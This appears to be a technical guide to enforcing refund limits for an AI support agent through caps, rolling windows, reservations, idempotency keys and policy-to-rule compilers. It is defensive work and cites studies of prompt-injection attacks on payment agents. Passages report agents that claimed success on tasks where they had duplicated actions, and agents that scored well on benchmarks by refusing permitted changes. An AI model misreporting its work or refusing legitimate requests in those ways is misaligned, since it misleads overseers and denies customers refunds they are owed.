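The operator sets the policy for each product, and both figures in the last row are optional. If the operator leaves them out, one call can still refund the price of the sofa. refund-guard denies any refund above the review threshold and gives the need for manual approval as the reason. The application has to supply the queue, the reviewer and a way to pay approved refunds.

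Some of the protection depends on the application passing the right numbers. The sum already refunded defaults to zero, so if a developer forgets to pass the earlier $60, a new refund function starts with $180 available. The developer's payment code must also forward the approved amount, because the checks on the amount have no effect if the code requests a full refund instead.

The library accepts the price in dollars or in minor units, which it divides by 100, and its documentation on PyPI lists no exception for yen. A payment of 18,000 yen therefore becomes 180, and the payment code has to reverse that conversion exactly. According to the troubleshooting advice, passing cents in the dollar field makes the library deny every refund as too large. The documented units suggest the opposite, because a $180 payment entered as 18000 would be read as $18,000, raising the refund limit a hundredfold.

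The project is frank about what refund-guard doesn't decide:

- who the user is, and whether the order belongs to them
- whether the stated reason is true
- whether repeating the provider call would pay twice
- whether the database is up to date across services
- whether the refund is safe with respect to fraud, chargebacks, tax or compliance

Both versions of the library run the same 26 test scenarios, which helps keep them consistent but doesn't measure how they perform at a real support desk.

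### Choosing the numbers from past refunds

The platform can choose its thresholds by counting the refunds it already makes at each size. Suppose its shops make 1,000 refunds on a typical day: 700 of up to $50, another 180 of up to $100, another 90 of up to $200, and 30 above $200. Suppose also a reviewer needs three minutes for each approval. These figures are invented, but an operator can get real ones from the payment records and by timing approvals for a week.

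| | Threshold of $50 | Threshold of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid without review | 700 | 880 |
| Approved by a person | 270 | 90 |
| Review time per day | 13.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Refused to the agent, handled by staff | 30 | 30 |
| Largest unattended payment | $50 | $100 |

The lower threshold adds nine hours of review a day and halves the largest payment the agent can make without review. At $30 an hour, the extra review costs $270 a day. If the 180 additional refunds average $75, reviewers would have to stop four wrong ones a day, or about 2%, to cover that cost. An operator can estimate the error rate by having staff check a sample of past refunds in that range. If the rate is well below 2%, the $100 threshold is the better choice, unless the shops have non-financial reasons to avoid mistakes.

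Counting refunds in wide price bands can hide a small change in the threshold that would save a lot of review time. If 40 of the 90 refunds above $100 are for one popular item priced at $104.99, raising the threshold from $100 to $105 cuts review from 4.5 hours to 2.5 and raises the largest unreviewed payment by only $5. A threshold of $100 would also send almost every refund at a furniture shop to a person but almost none at a sock shop, so the platform may want to set the threshold separately for each tenant.

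The cap involves a similar trade-off. Suppose staff take ten minutes to handle a refund from scratch, and 20 of the 30 largest refunds are for $300 or less. Raising the cap to $300 would turn those 20 into three-minute approvals and save 2 hours and 20 minutes a day, but a careless approval could cost $300 instead of $200.

The platform can also use the history to check whether the limits are compatible. The 90 refunds between $100 and $200 alone come to more than $9,000, so the agent's $5,000 daily limit would stop it well before the end of such a day. The platform would have to raise that limit or have the agent handle only some of the refunds.

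Past refunds mostly reflect what honest shoppers asked for. An attacker who discovers the $100 threshold will ask for $99, even if refunds of that size are rare in the records, and can keep asking until a limit on the total stops the payments.

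## Limiting totals per customer and per day

An amount cap applies to each call separately, so it doesn't limit the total paid out over several calls. The platform asks for approval only above $100, so a shopper with three recent orders can receive $100 on each without anyone approving the refunds, even though the code would refuse a single refund of $300. Similarly, a $180 refund on one order needs a person's approval, but it can go out without approval as two $90 refunds, because the order's balance covers both.

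A cumulative limit closes this gap by capping the total moved over a period. An ordinary rule on the AWS gateway can't check past payments, so the platform keeps a record of them and applies the limits in its own payment code. The limits are $300 per customer per day and $5,000 per day for the whole agent.

The same record can stop shoppers from splitting a refund to avoid approval. The code compares the $100 threshold with the customer's total refunds for the day that no person approved, instead of with each refund. After one $90 refund, a second $90 refund would bring that total to $180, so it waits for a person to approve it.

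### The largest unattended loss in a day

Let L be the limit per customer, A the limit for the agent, and n the number of customers who receive refunds that day. No customer receives more than L, so together they receive at most n × L. All their refunds also count towards A, so:

unattended loss per day ≤ min(A, n × L)

| Customers | Customer limits alone | With the agent limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
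| 16 | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| 17 | $5,100 | $5,000 |
| 1,000 | $300,000 | $5,000 |

The customer limit restricts losses more tightly when one person exploits the agent, and the agent limit does so when a mistake affects many people. For example, a help page that wrongly promises refunds for late parcels could lead the agent to pay 1,000 honest shoppers in a day. If the platform also applies the approval threshold to the total each customer can receive without review, L in the formula drops to $100, and ten customers can receive at most $1,000 before a review is required.

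The $5,000 cap applies to each day separately, so if a fault begins on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, the agent can lose $5,000 on each day in between. An alert shortens that time. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company's gateway for language-model traffic, with a spending rule that emails the user at 90% of an allowance and blocks further use at 100%. For the refund tool, an alert at $4,500 should go to the platform's staff. The gateway also turns new rules on by default, so that a cap isn't left off because someone forgot to enable it.

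A low agent limit can block customers at every shop. Seventeen customers with $300 each can use up the $5,000, and the agent then refuses everyone else until the limit resets. A limit of $1,000 per shop reduces this problem, because a fault at shop_902 then costs at most $1,000 and leaves $4,000 for the other shops.

On a busy platform, the agent limit is a weak defence because it must exceed the normal volume of refunds. Suppose legitimate refunds total $40,000 a day and the platform sets A at $50,000. A fault that starts in the evening can still take about $10,000. One that starts just after midnight can take more, by using up the allowance needed for legitimate refunds later in the day. An additional hourly limit of $4,000 would cap the first hour's loss at that amount, however much of the daily limit remained.

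### Calendar days and rolling windows

A daily limit can count from midnight or over the past 24 hours. Suppose a shopper with several orders receives three $100 refunds at 23:58 and asks for three more at 00:02. A calendar-day counter resets at midnight, so $600 goes out within minutes. With a rolling 24-hour window, the code still counts the first $300 and refuses all three later requests. Counting the agent's limit by calendar day leaves the same gap and lets $10,000 through around midnight.

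A calendar-day limit of L permits up to 2L within 24 hours, while a rolling 24-hour limit permits only L. The rolling limit therefore better contains a burst, which can finish before anyone reads an alert. Over a month the two hardly differ. With L set to $300, both let one customer receive about $9,000 in 30 days, so a platform worried about a shopper who takes $300 every day also needs a 30-day limit.

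Calendar days also need a time zone. The platform should fix one for each shop, because a shopper who could change the time zone in their profile could start a new day early. A rolling window avoids this problem but is harder to explain to customers, because their allowance returns in pieces, 24 hours after each payment. It also requires the code to add up individual payments, which is easy at 1,000 refunds a day. A much larger platform can store hourly totals and add the current hour to the previous 24. This covers slightly more than a day, so it never allows more than the limit.

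### Two refunds that read the same total

Suppose a customer has received $250 in refunds today, and two $50 refund requests on different orders arrive at the same moment. Only one fits within the $300 daily limit.

| Step | Refund A | Refund B | Paid in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $250 | | $250 |
| 2 | | Reads $250 | $250 |
| 3 | Finds that $300 is allowed and pays | | $300 |
| 4 | | Finds that $300 is allowed and pays | $350 |

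Each check is correct for the total it read. If each refund then saves its own result, the record will show $300 although $350 has gone out. Twenty simultaneous $50 refunds that all read $250 would bring the actual total to $1,250.

Programmers call this a race condition. It is rare in ordinary traffic, but a shopper can cause it deliberately by using several browser windows, and a model can cause it by requesting two refunds in one turn. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) examined 12 widely used programs for running online shops and found 22 vulnerabilities of this kind. Eight of the nine programs that supported gift vouchers let a customer spend more than the voucher was worth. In Magento, OpenCart and Oscar, a customer could buy one voucher and spend it any number of times by checking out in several windows at once.

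The researchers attacked their own installations, so they don't know how many live shops were exposed. For eight of the 22 attacks, they slowed the connection between the shop and its database by 200 milliseconds to make the requests more likely to overlap. But criminals have used the method too. In March 2014, an attacker sent thousands of simultaneous transfers to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, and overdrew account after account. Flexcoin lost all the Bitcoins it stored, and it shut down.

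A database transaction groups several steps so that they succeed or fail together, and the isolation level determines how far simultaneous transactions can affect each other. Raising the isolation level to the maximum would have left 17 of the 22 vulnerabilities in these shops, because the programs had not put the check and the update in the same transaction. Magento locked the stock record before changing it, but it had read the stock level earlier, outside the transaction, so the lock came too late.

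Developers may have fixed those programs since 2017, but *RACEDB*, by Chen, Kwon and Lee, still describes such races as a significant threat and notes that automated tools often miss them.

### Reserve, pay, then confirm

To prevent the race, the platform records the amount before it pays, and it makes the check and the record a single step that no other refund can interrupt:

1. **Reserve.** In one transaction, the code locks the customer's and the agent's records, adds up what they have used, and either refuses the refund or records it as reserved.
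2. **Pay.** Once the database has saved the reservation, the code sends the refund to the payment company.
3. **Confirm.** When the payment company reports success, the code marks the refund as paid.
4. **Release.** If the payment company definitely refuses the refund, the code cancels the reservation and the allowance returns.

The reservation might look like this in Python:

```python
def reserve(db, refund):
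    with db.transaction():
        db.lock_row("agents", refund.agent_id)
        db.lock_row("customers", refund.customer_id)

        earlier = db.find_refund(key=refund.key)
        if earlier is not None:
            return resume(earlier, refund)

        customer_used = db.used("customer", refund.customer_id)
        if customer_used + refund.amount > 30000:
            return deny("customer limit")

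        agent_used = db.used("agent", refund.agent_id)
        if agent_used + refund.amount > 500000:
            return deny("agent limit")

        db.insert_refund(refund, status="reserved")
        return allow()
```

With this code, refund A locks the records, reads $250, reserves $50 and releases the locks. Refund B waits for the locks, reads $300 and is refused. Every call takes the locks in the same order, because otherwise two calls could each hold one lock and wait forever for the other's. The code releases the locks before it contacts the payment company, so a slow reply doesn't delay other customers.

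Reserving the amount before paying also protects the limit if the application crashes. A crash between the two steps leaves a record that overstates what the customer has received, which is safe. If the application paid first, a crash before it recorded the payment would leave that payment out of the total.

The function `used` adds all open reservations, however old, to the payments confirmed in the past 24 hours. Counting a payment from the time of its reservation would reopen the gap at midnight. Suppose the platform reserves $300 in refunds at 09:00 on Monday, but a delay holds them until 08:00 on Tuesday. The allowance would return at 09:00 on Tuesday, and another $300 could go out an hour after the first. A refund waiting for a person's approval should also reserve its amount, and the reservation should expire with the approval request if nobody answers.

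*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states the reasoning behind reservations for an agent that pays merchants with instruments such as single-use virtual cards. For each card j, let r be the limit in the agent's ledger, u the limit the provider issued, and a the amount charged. The software records the ledger entry before it asks for the card, and the provider enforces the card's limit, so for every card:

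a ≤ u ≤ r

If the ledger's entries total no more than a budget B, the charges can't total more than B either, even if the software doesn't yet know what a merchant has charged. This depends on the provider rejecting any charge that is made without a card or that exceeds the card's limit, fees included.

In that design, the software never removes or lowers an entry, so an unused card takes up part of the budget permanently. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, does release reservations, but only if the software fails to sign the payment. Once a signed payment leaves the signing component, the agent could still send it, so the reservation becomes a debit. The refund platform can follow the same principle and release a reservation only when the payment can no longer happen.

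A platform can test its reservation code by adding a short delay between the check and the write, then sending twenty $50 refunds at once for a new test customer. Exactly six of the refunds should succeed.

### Recognising a retry

Reservations limit the total but don't stop the platform from paying the same refund twice. If a $50 refund on a $180 order times out and the code sends it again, both requests can go through unless they carry the same idempotency key.

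According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe saves its response to the first request with a given key once it begins processing that request. If a later request has the same key and amount, Stripe returns the saved response and makes no new refund. If the amount is different, Stripe returns an error. Clearpay's *idempotent requests* recommends the same practice, especially for partial refunds.

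The hard part is telling a retry from a new refund. After a timeout, the model may call issue_refund again, and the second call may differ slightly from the first. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing the key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, the contents of the request and a time bucket, such as the current hour. If the model rewords the reason for the refund, or the retry falls into the next bucket, the key changes and the shop pays twice. If a shopper returns two identical items separately within an hour, both refunds may get the same key, and the shopper receives only one refund.

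It is safer to derive the key from the record that created the debt. When the shopper asks to return an item or reports a lost parcel, the platform opens a case with its own number. It derives one key from that number and saves the key with the reservation, so every attempt uses the same key, even after a restart. If a later call on the case has a different amount, `resume` rejects it.

Agents that handle retries themselves can repeat an action when the original request is just slow. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on 25,930 simulated tasks, such as billing customers and sending emails, and introduced faults between the agent and the tools. In the main tests, the models were told to make each action happen exactly once. When an action had taken effect but the reply was lost, the frontier models repeated it in 0.5% of tasks, because they checked before retrying.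 When the original request was slow, they repeated the action in 56% of tasks.

Checking fails in that case because a slow request and a lost one look the same until the slow one arrives. An agent that always finishes its task has to resend a lost request, so it will also resend a slow one. Li proves that no amount of checking prevents this unless the agent knows the longest possible delay.

When every tool accepted a key, the share of tasks with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying. Having code attach the keys prevented most of these duplicates too, which supports letting the application handle keys. The agents also reported success in 90% of the tasks with duplicates, so their messages to the customer won't reveal a double payment. These figures come from actions other than refunds, because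 repeating a refund had no effect in this simulation. A real payment company may well accept a second partial refund.

### When the answer never arrives

Sometimes the platform sends a refund and hears nothing. It must not assume that the refund failed. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* gives advice for each situation:

| What the platform sees | What it knows | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
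| A timeout or a lost connection | Stripe may or may not have made the refund | Retry with the same key and amount |
| Error 409, because a request with this key is still running | The first attempt hasn't finished | Wait, then retry with the same key |
| Error 500 | The refund may exist despite the error | Look the refund up, because a retry returns the saved error |
| No result after 24 hours | Stripe may have deleted the key | Stop retrying and find out what happened |

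Stripe treats a deleted key as new, so a retry after the 24-hour limit can cause a second payment. These rules apply to version 1 of Stripe's interface. Version 2 keeps keys for 30 days and handles repeats differently. Clearpay recognises a repeated refund request even after 24 hours, so the platform has to set its retry period separately for each payment company.

The platform can find out what happened by looking up the refund at Stripe or waiting for a webhook, a message Stripe sends when something changes in the account. Either is easier if the platform attached its own case number to the original request. If neither shows the outcome, Stripe advises contacting its support team before repeating the operation.

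The reservation stays in place until the refund is resolved, even if that takes days. While a $180 refund is unresolved, the customer has $120 left under the limit. The agent should tell the customer that the refund is in progress, since it may still fail or may already have arrived.

*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether any more payments can happen from which payments did happen, two questions that operators tend to merge. An operator who pauses an agent still knows neither, because a request already sent may go through minutes later. To enforce the daily limit, the platform only needs to reserve enough to cover every payment that might still go out, but it also needs to know the outcome of each payment to close its accounts.

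The paper's payment service saves a claim on each command before sending it, so a retry can't send it again. The service was tested with five scripted clients, including one that replayed old requests and sent invalid ones. It received 8 to 24 payment requests, depending on the client, but made exactly eight attempts and four payments each time. In 864 other tests, with varied event orders, lost replies and database restarts, it settled 768 cases and correctly left 96 open. All the tests used a simulated payment company, so the results don't show how a real one behaves during an outage.

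In tests with several workers running at once, two workers asked the payment company about the same payment, and the answers reached the record in the wrong order. Nandi and colleagues fixed this by making each lookup and the matching update a single uninterrupted step. A refund platform could easily have the same fault. A retry job might read "pending" just before a webhook reports "paid", and then overwrite the newer status with the older one.

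### What counts towards the total

If a limit covers only card refunds, a shopper can get around it by asking for something else. After refunding $300, the agent could still issue a $100 voucher, add store credit or send a free replacement. The platform should count all of these toward the same total as refunds, with vouchers and credit at face value and replacements at the price the customer paid. It should count a voucher when the agent issues it, because the shopper may not spend it until months later.

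Separate totals for each currency have the same weakness. If the platform gave a customer the equivalent of $300 in each of three currencies, the real limit would be $900. For the daily total, the code should convert every payment to one currency at a rate the operator sets.

The platform also has to decide when a payment counts toward the limit. *APEX* (2026), a system for agents that pay for access to online services, computes daily spending from completed payments, so a request that never led to a payment doesn't use up the allowance. For refunds, the total should also include open reservations, because completed payments don't include refunds that are still pending.

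A limit per customer depends on how well the platform identifies customers. One person with five accounts can receive $1,500 a day. If refunds go only to the original card, the platform can add a limit per card, which covers all accounts that paid with it. A shared delivery address is weaker evidence that accounts belong to the same person, since families and whole apartment buildings share one, so a match should trigger human review of the refund instead of blocking it.

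Refunds by staff should count towards the customer's total but not the agent's. If an employee has just refunded $450 under their own login, the agent should not pay that customer anything more that day without a person's approval.

A payment has to satisfy all the limits at once. *AESP* instead approves a payment if any one of the agent's active policies permits it. That design suits separate permissions, such as one budget per supplier. If the refund platform used it and added a temporary $1,000 customer limit for the holidays, the $300 limit would no longer restrict refunds.

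### Several agents under one limit

A platform may run one agent for chat, another for email and a third for returns. If each has its own daily limit of $5,000, the platform can lose $15,000 a day. To cap the total at $5,000, the platform can either track all the agents' payments in one shared record or divide the $5,000 among them in advance.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases in which agents overran a budget, drawn from public issue reports in 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026. The money was spent on running language models, not on payments to customers. In the most expensive case, one user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. Khan looked for projects and reports that mentioned such problems, so the catalogue shows that they recur but not how often. A wider set of 110 entries, which adds missing features and requests for them, includes 27 about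 agents that kept retrying and 11 about agents that passed work to several others.

Khan reproduced the last problem with three agents running at the same time under a shared cap of 60 units. Each model call cost 23 units. Without a lock, all three agents checked the counter before any of them recorded its spending, and they spent a total of 69 units in each of 30 runs. With a lock and a reservation before each call, the total never exceeded the cap. The runs were almost identical, so they show how the error happens but don't measure how often it happens. The faulty version exceeded the cap only when the cap was too small for all three calls, so a test with a generous cap would have missed the error.

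The locked version let only one call through. It reserved 31 units for each call because the exact price of a model's answer isn't known in advance. Two reservations would have exceeded the 60-unit limit, although two calls at their real cost would have fit. A refund has a known amount, so the platform can reserve exactly that.

Giving each agent its own share of the budget avoids the shared counter and prevents agents from spending the same money twice. But a share can be too small to use while money goes unused elsewhere. When Khan split the 60 units three ways, no agent could cover a reservation of 31 from its 20 units, so none made a call. With 100 units, each had about 33, and all three ran. If the refund platform gave five agents $1,000 each, a busy chat agent might have to refuse refunds while the email agent had most of its money left. A shared record suits the platform better, since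 locking it takes very little time at 1,000 refunds a day.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that divides budgets when one agent hands work to another. The library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget, and an agent with a limit can't create an agent without one. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances, so an agent with $500 that handed over −$200 ended up with $700. The same version let an agent continue after its dollar budget had run out. Version 0.0.4 fixed both errors and requires every amount to be finite and at least zero. The platform's daily totals need the same rule, because a refund recorded as −$200 would let the customer claim another $200.

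Each Concordat budget applies to a single running agent, and the application has to report each dollar spent. If the platform started a new agent with a $300 budget for every conversation, a shopper could open ten conversations and receive $3,000, so the daily limit has to use a record that is kept across conversations.

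## Turning a written refund policy into rules and testing them

The limits so far are figures a programmer can type in, but most of a shop's refund policy is prose written for employees. The platform has to work out which sentences code can enforce and what each one means. If it gets either wrong, it can pay refunds the shop doesn't owe or refuse ones it does, even if the enforcement point works perfectly.

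### Sorting the sentences

Suppose that shop_417 gives the platform this policy:

1. The support agent may refund up to $200 at a time.
2. Customers may return an item within 30 days of delivery.
3. Refunds go back to the card that paid.
4. Before refunding a lost parcel, check that the courier has reported it lost.
5. Tell the customer the amount and get their agreement before paying.
6. If an item arrives damaged, refund a fair share of the price.
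7. Be generous with loyal customers when something has gone wrong.

| Sentence | What a decision needs | What code can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The call alone | The amount is at most 20000 cents |
| 2 | A record | The delivery date on the order |
| 3 | A record | The card on the payment record |
| 4 | A record | The courier's status for the parcel |
| 5 | An earlier step | The customer agreed to this amount |
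| 6 | Judgement | Only that the amount is within the price paid |
| 7 | Judgement | Nothing |

To enforce sentence 4, code should read the courier's status itself. The sentence reads like an instruction to do something first, but if code checked only that the agent had called the tracking tool, the agent could learn that a parcel had arrived and refund it anyway.

The shop can turn part of a judgement into a rule. It might replace "a fair share" with 20% for a scratch and 100% for an item that doesn't work, so that code can calculate the amount. Someone still has to decide whether the item is scratched or broken. Sentence 7 contains nothing that code can compare, so the platform should send goodwill payments to an employee or limit them to a small separate budget.

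### Translating the sentences

The platform's code already reads the destination from the payment record, which takes care of sentence 3. Sentences 1, 2, 4 and 5 might become:

```python
def check_policy(call, order, agreed, today):
    if call.amount > 20000:
        return deny("cap")

    if call.reason == "not_delivered":
        if order.delivery_status != "lost":
            return deny("not reported lost")
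    elif call.reason in ("returned", "damaged"):
        if order.delivered_on is None:
            return deny("no delivery date")
        if (today - order.delivered_on).days > 30:
            return deny("return window")
    else:
        return deny("unknown reason")

    if agreed != (order.order_id, call.amount):
        return deny("customer has not agreed")
    return allow()
```

The reason code determines which record the function checks, but it doesn't prove that the shop owes anything. The 30-day rule applies only to items that arrived. A lost parcel has no delivery date, so requiring one for every refund would block the $180 refund for the missing parcel.

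`agreed` holds the order and amount that the shopper accepted, ideally by pressing a button. A "yes" in the chat is harder to interpret, since it might answer a different question.

Turning the policy into code also requires decisions that the written policy doesn't make. This code allows a return on day 30 and applies the same window to damaged items, though sentence 2 mentions only returns. The shop should make these decisions rather than the programmer, because they are part of its refund policy.

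### Who writes the rules

An employee can write the rules for a seven-sentence refund policy in an afternoon. A platform with hundreds of shops might have a language model draft the rules, and would then need a way to find the model's mistakes.

Human review is one way to check the rules against the policy. Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, which uses a model to translate prose into formal rules. They warn that the translation is not guaranteed to be correct, so before using it they check for coverage (every requirement in the policy has a rule) and faithfulness (every rule is based on a requirement). A reviewer of the shop's policy could put each sentence beside its rule and would notice if sentence 4 had none.

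Another approach is automated verification. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the policy as a program, along with formal conditions that must hold before and after it runs. Generated tests look for ordinary bugs, and a program verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again. As with AWS's analysis of Cedar rules, a successful proof can't show that the limit is the one the shop meant, because a model wrote both the code and the conditions.

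A third approach generates rules for each request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, introduced a small language for rules on tool names and argument values. Adapted to the refund tool, a rule might read:

```
allow issue_refund
when { currency == "USD" and amount <= 20000 }
```

As in Cedar, a call needs a rule that allows it, and forbid rules override allow rules. People can write the rules, or a model can write them from the user's task and update them as the agent works. With GPT-4o, model-written rules reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though every request for wider permissions was approved during the test.

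Rules based on a request can miss a limit that the request doesn't mention. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and 5.6% of attacks still succeeded. They traced the successes to requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't name the recipient's account. Their own system, which takes its rules from a written policy, let no money reach the attacker. But in one task it also refused the legitimate payment, because the account number appeared only in the bill. A refund desk has a written policy, so the platform should start from that policy when writing its rules.

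### How NOMOS compiles a policy

NOMOS uses a model to extract rules and ordinary code to check and enforce them. It splits the policy into clauses and has the model match each clause to tools and a condition from a fixed list. It repeats this matching five times and keeps the rules that a majority of the runs produce. People write the list of conditions and the code that evaluates them, so setting up a new kind of business still takes manual work.

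Yu and colleagues tested the compiler on the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench, the customer-service simulation. Many extracted rules looked reasonable but couldn't work:

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | "Authenticate the user first" also blocked the two lookups that authenticate users | Exempt those lookups |
| A rule covers harmless reads | The agent needed the customer's agreement to check a flight's status | Apply the rule only to changes |
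| A rule reads an argument the tool lacks | A rule about insurance applied to the tool that changes flights | Remove the tool from the rule |
| No tool can satisfy the rule | A rule required authentication where no tool provided it | Drop the rule |

Such faults affected 29 of 79 candidate airline rules and 7 of 53 retail ones. After repairs and the removal of duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. In a separate extraction without the checks and the vote, eight of the compiler's 14 airline rules and three of its five retail rules couldn't function. A larger commercial model made some of the same errors. The structural checks take milliseconds because they use only the rule, the tool's schema and a few small tables.

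The enforced rules use only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, so if planted text leads the agent to claim that the customer has agreed, the claim has no effect. When a fact is missing, a rule that requires the customer's agreement blocks the call, but a rule that forbids a refund once the parcel has arrived allows the refund if nobody has looked up the parcel. The compiler therefore gives preference to rules that require agreement and authorization.

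NOMOS also uses up the customer's agreement on each attempt, even if the attempt fails. In one run, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and the rule blocked the agent's retry. The agent told the customer it couldn't complete the booking and passed the case to a person. The code above ties the agreement to an order and an amount, so it allows a retry only if both are unchanged. The idempotency key is still needed to prevent a second payment.

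The checks can't detect a policy sentence that the model never turned into a rule. The model produced candidate rules from only 8 of the 12 retail policy sections. The retail policy limits where refunds may go, but none of the compiled rules covered this. This is a serious gap for a refund tool, and a sentence-by-sentence coverage review should reveal it.

A rule can also be weaker than the policy sentence it implements. In the banking tests, a rule meant to block payments nobody had requested treated any payment to a known payee as requested. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent sent the attacker's payment to a payee from the account's history, and the rule allowed it.

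### How FORGE uses earlier events

FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results in a graph, with links from each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it against rules in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts. The fourth sentence of the shop's policy could become this rule, in slightly simplified form:

```
Deny(a) :-
    Actions(a),
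    is_tool(a, "issue_refund"),
    tool_arg(a, "reason") = "not_delivered",
    order = tool_arg(a, "order_id"),
    not ReportedLost(order).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the commas mean "and". Datalog treats a fact it can't derive as false, so if nobody has looked up the parcel, `not ReportedLost(order)` holds and FORGE refuses the refund. In the retail tests, FORGE kept each order's original payment method from an earlier lookup, and its rules checked later changes against it. A rule that has access only to the current call can't do this without querying the database.

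The graph can also show that an action depends on untrusted text, directly or through intermediate steps. This is less useful at a refund desk because FORGE treats everything the model writes as depending on all the messages it has received, so every refund depends on what the shopper wrote. A rule that refused such refunds would block all of them. Even with more selective rules on AgentDojo, FORGE lowered task completion without attacks from 83.7% to 62.5%, while reducing successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%.

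### Guiding the agent before it calls the tool

NOMOS and FORGE intervene when the agent proposes an action. By then the agent may have skipped a step or promised the shopper something the policy doesn't allow. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) instead turns the policy into a workflow graph, with steps such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and asking for agreement. A model drafts the graph and software checks its structure. In their tests, the researchers also compared the graph with the policy.

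Each time the user writes, a second model identifies which steps of the conversation are complete and sends the agent an instruction for the next one. For the missing parcel, the instruction might be to check the courier's status before mentioning a refund.

PolicyGuide stops the first unauthorized change after a user's message and explains what is missing, but it doesn't stop another until the user writes again. An agent can therefore get an unauthorized change through by immediately repeating the call, so a payment tool would still need its own checks in code.

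### Results for airline and retail agents

The three systems were tested with different models, so the change in each row means more than the differences between rows:

| System | Agent's model | Airline tasks completed | Retail tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% → 47.6% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| FORGE | Average of three frontier models | 74.7% → 81.5% | 86.3% → 87.4% |
| PolicyGuide | GPT 5.4 | 64.0% → 77.5% | 80.0% → 80.9% |

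NOMOS's changes in this table could be due to chance. Its airline gain is clearer when the agent has to complete the same task in all of two, three or four attempts.

An agent can also pass many of the airline benchmark's tasks by doing nothing. Kang and colleagues counted 24 tasks, out of 50, that require the agent to refuse a forbidden change, so an agent that never changed anything could pass up to 48% of the tasks. When Yu and colleagues repeated the airline test with Llama 3.3 70B, NOMOS raised task completion from 22.8% to 46.8%, but the agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs. Much of the improvement may therefore come from refusing to act.

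The retail tasks are a better guide for refunds because 107 of the 114 require a change. With NOMOS, the number of changes fell only slightly, from 611 to 582, while the share that broke the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. A separate set of handwritten rules identified the violations.

Those percentages depend on how one reads a sentence about agreement. If a single "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the retail rate before enforcement is 13.6% instead of 30.8%, and the rate after enforcement is 5.3%. The shop should likewise state whether one "yes" is enough when a customer returns two items at once.

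Handwritten rules did no better than compiled ones. With Gemma, the agent completed 42.8% of the airline tasks under 16 handwritten rules, 47.6% under ten rules that Gemma extracted, and 46.4% under a set that a commercial model produced for $1.02. Fifty tasks are too few to rank the methods reliably. Corners, the company behind NOMOS, has published the rules but not the software, so outsiders can't repeat the compilation.

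#### Wrongly refused calls

To look for wrong refusals, Yu and colleagues examined 109 calls that NOMOS would have refused in runs where the agent completed its task without NOMOS. Another model, acting as a judge, considered 57 of them permissible. For 48 of those 57, the answer depended on whether one "yes" covers several changes. In six more, the records supported NOMOS. The other three were clearly wrong refusals, and the researchers found a fourth that the judge had missed.

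All four errors came from the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", which the compiler had turned into a ban on changing the cabin as well as the flights. The policy allows a passenger to move to a better cabin on the same flights. The handwritten rules contained the same misreading, so comparing the two sets of rules showed no disagreement. A test can miss an error if its author misread the policy in the same way as the rule's author.

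Kang and colleagues found a worse trade-off when they tested ToolGuard, another system that turns a policy into code. On the airline tasks, it raised the success rate for refusing forbidden changes from 86.5% to 96.9%, but cut the rate for making permitted ones from 43.3% to 21.2%. PolicyGuide raised both, to 97.9% and 58.7%. Operators should report the two success rates separately, because an average can hide how often the rules block customers' legitimate requests.

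#### Delay

Checks in code add little delay. NOMOS takes about three microseconds per decision, and a simulated airline conversation lasted 21.3 seconds with it and 20.1 without. Palumbo and colleagues measured a median of less than a millisecond per decision for FORGE, which raised median task time by less than 7% and average cost by less than 4%. In Yu and colleagues' test, a version that asked a language model to approve each change took 37.1 seconds per conversation, and its task success didn't differ significantly from NOMOS's. PolicyGuide needs at least one extra model call each time the user writes. The extra calls help little in retail, where few requirements depend on a fixed order of steps.

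### Testing each limit

Each test's expected result should come from the policy's wording, because a test based on the code repeats the code's mistakes. AWS's "$500 or less" rule refuses exactly $500, an error that tests at $499 and $501 would miss.

The platform should test each limit with values just below, at and just above it. Each test should be set up so that no other rule can affect the result. On a $180 order, for example, the balance check refuses a $201 refund even if the $200 cap is missing, so the refusal doesn't show that the cap works.

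| Limit | Setup | Requests | Expected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | $180 order | $99.99, $100, $100.01 | Pay, pay, wait for approval |
| Single refund | $500 order | $199.99, $200, $200.01 | Wait, wait, refuse |
| Order balance | $180 order | $179.99, $180, $180.01 | Wait, wait, refuse |
| Customer's daily total | $250 already refunded with approval | $49.99, $50, $50.01 | Pay, pay, refuse |
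| Agent's daily total | $4,950 already refunded to others | $49.99, $50, $50.01 | Pay, pay, refuse |
| Return window | Items delivered 29, 30 and 31 days ago | $50 for each | Pay, pay, refuse |

Each row describes three separate tests that start from the same state. The tests should check the reason for each refusal as well as the decision, to make sure that the intended rule caused the refusal.

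The remaining tests start from a valid call and damage one thing at a time:

- **Missing and malformed values.** Remove each field in turn, then replace it with null, an empty string or the wrong type. Try zero, a negative amount and NaN, and add a field that the tool doesn't accept.
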